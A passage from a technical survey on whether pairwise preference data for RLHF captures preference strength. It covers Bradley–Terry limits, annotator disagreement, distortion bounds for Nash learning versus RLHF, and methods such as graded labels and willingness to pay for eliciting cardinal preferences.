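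Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two typo answers differ by 1 unit of value and are 0.1 apart, while the treatment plans differ by 20 units and are 4 apart. The ratio of value difference to distance is 10 for the typo answers and 5 for the treatment plans. Judges will choose more consistently between the typo answers, and a Bradley–Terry fit will assign them the larger utility difference, although the treatment plans differ 20 times as much in value. This is a particular problem for safety because dangerous errors are often hard to spot.

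### When each pair has one label

*ResponseRank* acknowledges that when each pair has only one label, as is usual, an unconstrained fit could push the utility differences toward infinity. The argument that comparisons can reveal preference strength therefore depends on the network's ability to pool similar pairs, as in the example with 1,000 concise answers.

Pooling works best for differences that come up often, such as length or tone. Suppose a dataset contains only ten pairs in which one answer recommends a dangerous dose, and all ten labels favor the safe answer. Unanimous labels would occur 35 percent of the time if the true preference probability were 0.9, and 99.9 percent of the time if it were 0.9999. The ten labels are therefore compatible with log-odds of either 2.2 or 9.2. The size of the learned difference then depends mostly on regularization and on how the network generalizes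 from other pairs.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models can distinguish clear preferences from close ones, using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 response pairs, each judged by four annotators. The table shows the average probability that a reward model gave to whichever response it favored, so the lowest possible value is 0.5.

| Reward model | No annotator rejected the majority's choice | Most annotators called it a tie |
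|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a public 27-billion-parameter model | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, every annotator's label | 0.67 | 0.58 |

All three models were more confident about clear preferences than about ties, which supports the claim that reward models learn something about preference strength. But confidence is a crude measure of strength. Skywork's average confidence corresponds to log-odds of 1.66 for clear preferences and 1.15 for ties, even though most annotators had no preference between the tied answers.

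### When judges disagree with one another

A preference probability of 0.8 can mean that every judge leans toward one response but sometimes picks the other, or that 80 percent of judges always want one response and 20 percent always want the other. Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences in about 39 percent of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2. Over 75 percent of these disagreements had to do with factors such as the length or complexity of the answers, or a prompt that allowed more than one reading, rather than with mistakes.

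When people differ, the log-odds measure how lopsided the vote is. The table describes three invented populations choosing between responses A and B. In the first two, each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$. The third is the earlier college admissions example, with the same utilities. There, A leaves out the Pell Grant, and each person always chooses the response that is better for them.

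| Population | Share choosing A | Log-odds | Average utility of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 1.39 from A | 0.8 | 1.39 | +1.39 |
| 85% gain 2.77 from A, 15% lose 20 | 0.8 | 1.39 | −0.64 |
| 80% gain 1 from A, 20% lose 50 | 0.8 | 1.39 | −9.2 |

Pooled comparisons from the three populations look the same no matter how many a developer collects, but A is the better response on average only in the first population. The problem remains even if every individual follows Bradley–Terry perfectly, as in the second population. The logistic curve flattens at the ends, so a person who loses 20 units from A lowers A's share of the vote barely more than a person who loses 5.

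*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states a general result about the function $F$ that turns the difference in a person's utility between two responses into a choice probability. Unless $F$ is a straight line, pooled choice probabilities cannot reliably identify the response with the highest average utility, even when there are only two responses. If $F$ were a straight line, the average of the probabilities would equal the probability at the average utility difference, so that average difference could be recovered.

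With more than two responses, a Bradley–Terry fit to mixed data ranks them by Borda score, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case where comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score. At the minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to each reward $r(y)$ must be zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

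where $z$ is a randomly drawn response. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for $y$, and it rises steadily with $r(y)$. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to Zermelo, whose work came before Bradley and Terry's.

In the Pell Grant example, leaving the grant out has a Borda score of 0.65 and mentioning it has a score of 0.35, counting a comparison with an identical copy as half a win. The reward model therefore gives a higher reward to leaving it out, although mentioning it gives higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that any method that learns a utility function from unlimited comparisons of this kind will, for some population, produce a ranking that differs from the ranking by average utility. For example,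 no such method can get the populations in both the first and third rows of the table right.

Many developers discard even the information about agreement by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. A vote of 51 to 49 then produces the same label as a vote of 99 to 1. According to Halpern and colleagues, a model fitted to these labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority votes they win.

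Recording who made each comparison can recover some information about preference strength. If each person makes only one comparison, a population indifferent between two responses looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues review studies in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. In this setting, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population and their proportions. A developer could then optimize average utility or another measure of welfare.

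### Whether choices follow the logistic curve

Even if a single judge repeats the same comparison endlessly, choice frequencies can't be converted into preference strength without knowing how the noise is distributed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that without assumptions about the noise, one cannot even infer which option a person prefers on average. Suppose a judge finds $y$ better than $y'$ by 1 unit on 80 percent of days and worse by 9 units on the other 20 percent. The judge chooses $y$ 80 percent of the time, even though $y$ is worse by 1 unit on average.

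A study's conclusion can depend on what it assumes about noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite work by Buschena and Zilberman, who analyzed one set of choices between gambles in two ways. When they assumed the same amount of noise in every choice, theories that depart from expected utility fitted better. When they let the noise vary, those theories no longer had an advantage. Bradley–Terry assumes constant noise, because it uses the same logistic curve with the same $\beta$ for every pair. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can replace some of these assumptions, but ordinary preference datasets don't include them.

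Whitfill and Slocum compared the Bradley–Terry assumption with preference strengths that people reported directly. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgments from five labelers, who stated how much they would pay to receive the better of two answers. After adjusting for each labeler's scale, Whitfill and Slocum found that the distribution of amounts was more peaked than a logistic distribution and its tails fell off faster, which they take as evidence against Bradley–Terry.

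This finding is weaker evidence than it seems. Bradley–Terry specifies how one judge's choices vary for a given pair, but doesn't specify how strengths are distributed across pairs. A dataset full of nearly identical answers would have a sharp peak at zero even if every judge followed the model exactly. A direct test would need many judgments of the same pair, but the training data in CardinalPrefs have only one labeler per pair.

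The second finding bears more directly on whether ordinary training recovers strength. Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the stated amounts and another on only the direction of each preference, then used both to predict the amounts for new pairs. The first model's mean squared error was 55.92 percent lower. They argue that the errors should have been similar if ordinal training had already captured strength. Some of the improvement may have come from training the first model to minimize squared error on these amounts, since it could learn to make cautious predictions when it was unsure. Comparing how well each model ranks pairs from weak to strong preferences would help, because the ranking does not depend on the size of the predictions. Still, a gap this large makes it hard to believe that binary labels supply all the strength information a model needs.

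### Two developers with identical data

Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem shows that comparison labels can omit preference strength even when they contain no errors. Suppose an algorithm uses only ordinal comparisons between responses to the same prompt to choose a model from a feasible set. No such algorithm can choose the developer's favorite model for every feasible set and every preference the developer might have.

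Two models and two prompts are enough for the proof. Model 1 gives the better answer to prompt 1, Model 2 gives the better answer to prompt 2, and they behave identically on all other prompts. Two developers agree on which answers are better but weigh the prompts differently. The utilities below are illustrative.

| | Model 1's advantage on prompt 1 | Model 2's advantage on prompt 2 | Preferred model |
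|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 3 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Second developer | 1 | 3 | Model 2 |

Both developers label every pair of answers the same way, so their datasets are identical however many comparisons they collect. A deterministic algorithm therefore returns the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them. Choosing at random still gives at least one developer the worse model at least half the time, whatever probabilities the algorithm uses.

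The theorem assumes that the developer can rank any two models and that the rankings are transitive, continuous, and independent. Independence means that if the developer prefers one model to another, mixing each with the same third model in the same proportions does not change the preference. Under these conditions, a model's value is the sum of its expected utilities on the individual prompts. Each prompt can have its own zero point, but all prompts must share one unit. Comparisons within each prompt are not enough to put utilities from different prompts in the same unit.

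The feasible set must also require a trade-off between prompts. If one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, both developers would want it. Because the theorem requires success for every possible preference, it does not establish how often an algorithm will fail in practice or how much utility it will lose.

The Bradley–Terry defense objects mainly to the example's assumption that the labels contain no noise. If both developers chose inconsistently, with $\beta = 1$ on both prompts, the first would have log-odds of 3 and 1 and the second would have log-odds of 1 and 3. Their data would then differ, so an algorithm could give each of them the right model. But if the second developer finds prompt 1 easy to judge and prompt 2 hard, so that $\beta$ is 3 on the first and $1/3$ on the second, both developers have log-odds of 3 and 1 and their data are identical again. An algorithm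 can use noise to learn how to trade one prompt against another only if $\beta$ is the same on both, or if the developer knows how it differs. *ResponseRank* similarly notes that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing utilities between the two.

Comparisons that involve more than one prompt can avoid the problem. A developer might be indifferent between a guaranteed spelling mistake on one prompt and a 1-in-500 chance of a dangerous dose on another. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility reasoning, the dangerous dose is then 500 times as bad as the spelling mistake. This judgment is still ordinal, but it reveals preference strength because it compares gambles, which a choice between two answers does not.

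### How win rate can still be the only grounded evaluation

A theorem by Zhang and Ranganath seems to support the opposite conclusion. They prove that the only evaluations grounded in comparison data are win rates or averages of $h(P)$, where $P$ is the preference probability and $h$ is strictly increasing. The proof starts with one prompt, and a model and an opponent that each give a fixed answer. The score must then rise with $P$, so it is $h(P)$. Every other case is a mixture of these cases, weighted by how often they occur, so the score is the average of $h(P)$.

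The two theorems are compatible. The developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof have the same data, so any evaluation that depends only on the data must give each model the same score for both developers, whatever $h$ is. In the earlier example with three prompts, Model A fixes a medical error and Model B makes two small improvements. With unanimous judges, B scores $(2h(1) + h(0))/3$ against A, and A scores $(h(1) + 2h(0))/3$ against B. B scores higher for every strictly increasing $h$, although A has the higher average utility.

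Zhang and Ranganath reach a different conclusion from Whitfill and Slocum because they start with a different question. Zhang and Ranganath treat the comparison data as the definition of the task and ask which evaluations use nothing else. By that standard, even average reward relies on an extra assumption, because it equals a log-odds win rate plus a constant only if Bradley–Terry holds. They conclude that researchers should evaluate and train models by win rate. Whitfill and Slocum ask which data would be enough to find what the developer wants from a model. Ordinal labels are not enough, so they conclude that developers should collect different data.

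Zhang and Ranganath's framework leaves developers one way to account for preference strength, which is to choose the distribution of prompts. If medical questions made up more than half of the prompts in the three-prompt example, instead of one third, A would have the higher win rate. If the developer weighted each prompt by the utility at stake, A would win 99.6 percent of the weighted comparisons. When two models are compared on unanimous labels, these weights always give the higher win rate to the model with the higher average utility. But the developer needs another source for the weights, because comparisons within each prompt do not provide them.

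## How much average benefit can be lost when strength is unknown?

A method that uses only comparisons cannot always find the response with the highest average utility, but under the Bradley–Terry model the loss can be limited. Gölz and colleagues calculated the limit for Nash learning and proved that no method can guarantee more from one comparison per person. If people choose a worthless response over an ideal one 1 percent of the time, Nash learning achieves at least 43 percent of the best possible average utility. RLHF has a weaker guarantee, and in some settings none.

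### Distortion

Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of what was possible.

The idea comes from *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006), which defined it for elections where voters have an exact utility for each candidate but report only a ranking. Suppose 51 of 100 voters value both candidates at about 0.5 and slightly prefer A, while the other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins with an average utility of about 0.255. B would have provided about 0.745, or 2.9 times as much.

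Losses can get much worse with more candidates. According to Gölz and colleagues, the Borda rule has infinite distortion if voters always choose the candidate they prefer. Even for rules that pick the winner partly at random, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of candidates. This growth would make any guarantee useless for a language model, which has a practically unlimited number of possible responses.

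Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, so choices carry some information about strength. They consider one prompt at a time, with utilities between 0 and 1 and the same sharpness $\beta$ for everyone. The method can collect comparisons from any number of people. If KL divergence from the reference policy is limited, the best achievable average is that of the best policy within the same limit, so a method is not penalized for missing responses that the limit rules out.

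### Nash learning as a game

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model and works with preference probabilities directly. It treats training as a game between two players, who each choose a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the first player's payoff for a pair of responses is the win-minus-loss difference

$$M(y, y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y).$$

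The second player receives the negative of this amount. The first player looks for the policy with the best worst-case payoff:

$$\pi_{\text{Nash}} \in \arg\max_{\pi_1}\, \min_{\pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_1,\, y' \sim \pi_2}\big[M(y, y')\big].$$

Both players choose from the same set of policies, and either could copy the other and get an average payoff of zero. At the equilibrium, therefore, no allowed policy beats the Nash policy more than half the time. (The payoffs could also be preference strengths, if labelers reported them.)

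In the earlier example with three responses, A beats both B and C, but B has the highest Borda score. RLHF without a KL limit therefore chooses B, while Nash learning chooses A. If no single response beats every alternative, the Nash policy may choose randomly among several. Without a KL limit, the Nash policy is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries. Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with introducing this rule and Fishburn with developing it.

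### The bounds

For Nash learning, the distortion is at most

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

with or without a KL limit. For large $\beta$, this is close to $\beta/2$. The Borda rule, and therefore RLHF without a KL limit, has a distortion of at most $D(\beta)^2$. Gölz and colleagues also constructed populations for which Borda's distortion approaches $\beta$ or more as $\beta$ grows, about twice the Nash figure. The table gives the values of their formulas.

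| Sharpness $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash learning | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

The figure of 43 percent corresponds to $\beta \approx 4.60$, where $D(\beta)$ is about 2.34. Gölz and colleagues consider this a reasonable worst-case guarantee.

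The Borda figures also apply to chatbot leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, that fit a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes. For large $\beta$, the top model on such a leaderboard could give the average user only about $1/\beta$ as much utility as another model on the list.

### Why win probabilities limit the loss

The proof for Nash learning replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Suppose two responses have utilities $u$ and $v$ for a particular person. The probability that the person chooses the first one satisfies

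$$\sigma\big(\beta(u - v)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u - c\,v, \qquad c = \sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

When $u$ is larger than $v$, the curve lies below its tangent at the center, which has slope $\beta/4$. When $u$ is smaller, the curve lies below the straight line from its left end to its center, which has slope $c$. In both cases, the right-hand side is at least as high as that line, because $c$ is at most $\beta/4$ and utilities are never negative.

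The right-hand side is linear, so averaging over people turns $u$ and $v$ into average utilities. Now let the Nash policy $\pi_{\text{Nash}}$ play against the policy with the highest average utility, $\pi^{\text{best}}$. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. Writing $U$ for average utility,

$$0 \le \tfrac{\beta}{4}\, U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) - c\, U(\pi^{\text{best}}).$$

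Rearranging gives $U(\pi^{\text{best}})/U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) \le \beta/(4c)$, which equals $D(\beta)$. At $\beta = 5$, the slopes $\beta/4$ and $c$ are 1.25 and 0.493, and their ratio is 2.53. The Borda proof uses the inequality twice, which squares the factor, because a Borda score compares each response with the comparison source rather than with the other response.

A simple example shows that no method can guarantee more. Let $\beta = 5$, and suppose 2.5 percent of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.5 percent value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. With these values, each response in any comparison is equally likely to win, so the data can't reveal which response is special. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, and the others have just under 0.01. With enough responses to choose from, any method will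 almost certainly pick one of the others, whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 2.53.

### Why sharper choices reveal less

The guarantee gets worse as $\beta$ rises and people choose more consistently, because consistent choices provide less information about preference strength. Suppose one person would gain 0.2 from a response and another would gain 1. At $\beta = 1$, they choose it with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.73. The second person's probability is 4.6 times as far above one half as the first person's, which is close to the true ratio of 5. At $\beta = 10$, the probabilities are 0.88 and almost 1, so the person with five times as much at stake has only 1.3 times as much influence on the total.

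When choices are noisy, estimating the averages accurately takes more comparisons. The bounds above don't account for this because they assume unlimited data.

### What repeated comparisons add

The coin-flip example applies to every method only if each person makes a single comparison. With several comparisons per person, Gölz and colleagues prove the same limit for methods, including Nash learning and Borda, that give almost no probability to a response that loses every majority vote. A method that maximizes average utility is not one of these methods, because it must sometimes choose such a response, as with mentioning the Pell Grant in the earlier college admissions example.

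Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that repetition can remove the loss. In their setting, a person compares two models on the same task $d$ times, and the first model wins $W$ of these comparisons. They estimate the difference in utility as

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k.$$

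The expected value of this estimate is the sum of the first $d$ terms of an infinite series for the true difference, so the bias shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. Averaging the estimates over many people and tasks ranks the models correctly by average utility. If the closest two models differ by $\Delta$, the number of repetitions needed grows only in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. The more obvious method of capping each estimated difference at 1 before averaging needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repetitions because the cap lowers large differences.

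The logarithm leaves out a constant that depends on $\beta$. If $\beta = 5$ and the true difference is 1, the average estimate is only about 0.57 after 10 repetitions and 0.92 after 100. The result also requires a known $\beta$ and independent choices, but a person who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it. Existing data contain far less repetition. Aiyer and Shao note that a Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user across all tasks.

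### RLHF with a KL limit

With a KL limit, RLHF's losses can be far larger than the Borda figures. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$, and their analysis also covers DPO. Their example has three kinds of response, $a$, $b$ and $c$. With $\beta = 10$, nearly everyone values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, but about one person in 2,200 values $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. The average utility of $a$ is therefore about 220 times that of $b$.

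Suppose that almost all the comparisons involving $a$ or $b$ are against $c$. Then $b$ wins about 5.0 comparisons in 10,000 and $a$ wins about 3.5, because the tiny group of enthusiasts for $b$ outweighs the majority's mild preference for $a$. The reward model therefore gives $b$ a higher reward than $a$. Although $c$ has the highest reward and the highest average utility, the KL limit keeps it out of reach because the reference policy produces $a$ and $b$ equally often and $c$ almost never. RLHF must therefore choose between $a$ and $b$, and it chooses $b$. Nash learning avoids this mistake because its opponent has the same KL limit, so the comparison between $a$ and $b$ decides the game.

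The distortion has no upper limit if the choice of one response in a pair is correlated with the choice of the other. Gölz and colleagues find this worrying for Chatbot Arena, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the source of the compared responses and the reference policy. They analyze RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards before training the policy. In a representative case, the distortion is of order $\beta B$, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the source and the reference policy. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order $\beta$, the same as for Nash learning up to a constant. They conclude that the loss is moderate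 unless the mismatch is extreme.

The mismatch in the three-response example is extreme, because the reference policy has to produce $c$ with a probability of around $e^{-1000}$ or less for the loss to be near a factor of 220. By comparison, a response that is a million times as likely under one distribution as under the other requires a $B$ of only 13.8. But language models build responses word by word, and small differences add up. If each word of a 500-word answer is 10 percent more likely under one distribution, the logarithm of the ratio is about 48. The reassuring result therefore applies best when the reference policy wrote the responses that people compared, and less well when developers reuse comparisons of another model's answers.

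### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Some groups can lose a lot even when the average for the whole population is good. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash guarantee to groups that developers name in advance, such as older users or parents, and these groups may overlap. Its method, GLHF, keeps a separate policy for each group and answers each user with a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the policy and weight of every group the person belongs to.

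With enough data, every group's distortion is at most $D(\beta)$, measured against the best single policy for that group. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more. If the members of a group share a favorite response and the KL limit allows the model to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They rescaled the ratings to serve as utilities, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured average utility on people held out of training. The six overlapping groups were everyone and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas. The table shows the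 distortion of the worst-off group, averaged over many runs.

| Method | Coffee, choices always follow the ratings | Coffee, $\beta = 4$ | Sky answers, choices always follow the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| No training, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the main coffee test, GLHF reduced worst-group distortion by 0.20 compared with Nash learning, with a 95 percent interval from 0.15 to 0.25. Serving coffees at random was also better for the worst-off group than Nash learning, which raised the average for the population but lowered it for several groups. The results are encouraging because perfectly consistent choices correspond to an infinite $\beta$, for which the theory provides no guarantee. But Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups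 by judgment after looking at part of the data, and they call both studies exploratory. The stakes were also low, since the worst options were a bad cup of coffee and a wrong explanation of the sky.

### What the bounds mean for severe harm

Suppose a utility of 0 represents a grave harm and ordinary answers are worth nearly 1. At $\beta = 5$, a distortion of 2.53 permits an average utility as low as about 0.4. A model would have that average if it gave gravely harmful answers 60 percent of the time and ideal answers otherwise.

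Nash learning would do much better than this if people broadly agreed about the best answer. The worst case in the proof is a population in which almost everyone finds every response nearly worthless, which is very different from ordinary use. Brodkey and colleagues prove a second bound that takes agreement into account. Let $R$ be the average utility people would get if each received their own favorite response, minus the average utility of the best single policy. Then

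$$U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) \ge U(\pi^{\text{best}}) - \big(D(\beta) - 1\big)\,R.$$

If everyone's favorite is worth 1 and the best policy averages 0.99, then $R$ is 0.01, and at $\beta = 5$ the Nash policy averages at least 0.975. That is far better than 0.4, but a policy with that average could still cause grave harm in one response out of 40.

Distortion can also be low when the chosen answer gravely harms a minority. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and 95 percent of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.98. The other 5 percent value A at 0, because it gravely harms them, and B at 1. A wins 52 percent of comparisons, so Nash learning without a KL limit always chooses it. The average utility is 0.95 for A and 0.981 for B, a ratio of only 1.03.

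The ratio is small because it measures utility upward from grave harm, and nearly everyone is far above that level. The average shortfall from ideal is 0.05 for A and 0.019 for B, so A is 2.6 times as bad by that measure. Comparisons cannot show which zero point is right, because Bradley–Terry choices depend only on differences in utility.

Including graver harms in the scale also weakens the guarantee. $\beta$ describes how consistently people choose across the whole utility range from 0 to 1. If the bottom of that range represents a worse harm, everyday differences become smaller fractions of the range, and $\beta$ must be larger to explain the same choices. Suppose people reject an obvious spelling mistake 99.9 percent of the time, and the mistake lowers their utility by 0.01 on a scale where 0 is grave harm. Under Bradley–Terry, $\beta$ must then be about 690, and the distortion bound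 is about 345. Nash learning would guarantee an average utility of only 0.003, even if ideal answers were available to everyone.

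## Can people report how strong their preferences are?

People can report roughly how much better one response is than another, and these reports contain information that a bare choice does not. But no method tried so far yields numbers that mean the same thing for different people, and none detects a harm that the annotator misses. The table lists the main ways of collecting preference strength.

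| Method | What the annotator does | What the answers provide | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded comparison | Picks a label such as "slightly better" or "much better" | An order of strengths, in a few steps | Everyone draws the line between labels in the same place |
| Separate ratings | Scores each response, often from 1 to 5 | A rating gap, and a level for each response | One point means the same anywhere on the scale |
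| Willingness to pay | Names an amount of money for getting the better response | A number with a zero and a unit | A dollar is worth the same in every answer |
| Comparing two preferences | Says which of two preferences is stronger | An order of strengths, which can become a fine scale | People can compare strengths across topics |
| Indirect signs | Only chooses, while the developer records response time or agreement | A rough order of strengths | Little besides strength affects the sign |

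### Graded comparisons

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"). They left out zero to discourage noncommittal answers. Annotators could also mark both responses as invalid, but the researchers excluded those answers from the data. An annotator with no preference between two valid responses therefore had to report one anyway. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that ordinary preference data also includes answers that reflect no preference, alongside answers that reflect stable preferences and weak ones that depend on how the task is set up.

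The labels rank preferences by strength, but they don't specify how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better". Developers who code the labels from 1 to 3 assume equal steps between them, and a lethal dosing error can then count for at most three times as much as a slight preference about style. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta collected four levels of preference strength for its Llama 3 models, then merged the top two and discarded the comparisons with the lower two.

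Liu and colleagues want to make the words more precise with a guideline telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer the response. They assume that annotators' guesses are right on average, as in a weight-judging competition where 787 guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The guideline gives every annotator the same scale, but the scale measures preference probability. If two responses differed only by an obvious typo, the one without it would get the strongest label because almost everyone would prefer it.

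### How filtering changes the agreement figures

Researchers usually measure agreement on graded labels with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1. The table includes figures from Zhang and colleagues, who used all the annotations in two datasets, and from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor to HelpSteer2-Preference with over 40,000 comparisons.

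| Labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| MultiPref, graded comparisons, unfiltered | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, gaps between separate ratings, unfiltered | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, graded comparisons, unfiltered | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, after removing outliers | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, after also dropping near-ties | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after removing outliers | 0.890 |

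The jump from 0.489 to 0.843 comes from how Wang and colleagues removed outliers. For each pair of responses, they kept the three annotations closest to one another and averaged them. They then dropped the 10 percent of pairs for which even these three spanned more than two points. Suppose five annotators answer −3, −2, 1, 2 and 3. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 3, and the pair enters the dataset labelled "better". Two of the five annotators thought the other response was better or much better, but the label doesn't reflect their answers. Finally, Wang and colleagues dropped the 22 percent of pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as a pair rated −1, −1 and 1. This removed many of the remaining disagreements about which response was better.

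Filtering makes sense if the outliers were careless, and it probably gives a reward model cleaner labels to learn from. But the filtered kappa measures agreement among people whom the researchers selected for agreeing. The raw kappa of 0.489 is better evidence of how reliably people can report preference strength, and Wang and colleagues call it moderate. The discarded disagreements are also not all mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found annotators with significant preferences in opposite directions for 11 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent of those in HelpSteer2.

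The same filter affects a test of whether stronger labels are more trustworthy. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) held out one HelpSteer3 annotator at a time and examined pairs where the others agreed on which response was better. When the others' average strength was between 1 and 1.5, the held-out annotator chose the same response in 96.35 percent of cases. When it was above 1.5, the held-out annotator chose the same response in all 3,929 cases.

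The perfect score is weaker support for graded labels than it looks, because it follows from how HelpSteer3 filters its data. The dataset keeps three annotations per pair and excludes any pair whose annotations span more than two points. If two annotators average 2 or more, a third who prefers the other response must be at least three points away from one of them, so the filter would already have removed the pair. Khorasani and colleagues conclude only that the labels are relevant to strength, and say the test does not establish that the steps between them are equal.

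### Separate ratings

An annotator can also score each response separately, and a developer can subtract one score from the other. Unlike a comparison, this lets the annotator record that both responses are terrible, by giving both the lowest score. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5 before comparing the two, and the differences between ratings correlated strongly with the graded comparisons (0.90). Some of this correlation may come from annotators trying to be consistent with the ratings they had just given.

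A five-point scale is too coarse to capture many preferences. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. People may also avoid the middle of the scale. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which presents a model that writes questions about research papers, tried 1-to-5 ratings in a pilot. After a quarter of the annotations, over 85 percent of the ratings were 1 or 5, which made the scale nearly binary.

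Rating gaps also depend on how each person uses the numbers. One annotator may give two answers a 5 and a 4 while another gives them a 4 and a 1, though both prefer the first answer equally strongly. Whitfill and Slocum point out that even for a single person, a response rated 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum measured preference strength in money for their CardinalPrefs dataset because money has a natural zero and equal units. The labelers estimated that naming an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer per item than a plain comparison. This estimate is anecdotal, but it suggests that cardinal labels need not take much longer to collect.

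The amounts seem to track importance. In a randomly chosen high-value example (6.34), one response explained common data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error message. In a low-value example (0.13), both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative. The first value is about 49 times the second, a ratio that a three-step scale cannot represent.

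Whitfill and Slocum also tested whether the amounts predict how a person would trade one prompt against another. They took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers named an amount for each prompt and then said which model they preferred overall. A method that used the amounts identified the labeler's preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for a method that used only the direction of each preference. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the first was right 91.7 percent of the time and the second 33.3 percent. This is good evidence that people can report strength consistently enough to predict their own trade-offs, but it does not show that one person's amounts are comparable with another's.

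The method assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 to someone is five times as good as one worth $1. This is reasonable for small amounts but fails for grave harms, because nobody can pay more than they have, and avoiding a lethal error and avoiding a crippling one might each be worth everything a person owns. The labelers also never paid the amounts they named, and people may name larger sums when the money is imaginary. Rescaling each labeler's amounts would remove a uniform exaggeration, but not one that affects only some kinds of harm.

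### Comparing two preferences

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid numbers altogether. Their annotator sees two comparisons, say A preferred to B and C preferred to D, and says which preference is stronger. In terms of utility, choosing the first means

$$u(A) - u(B) > u(C) - u(D).$$

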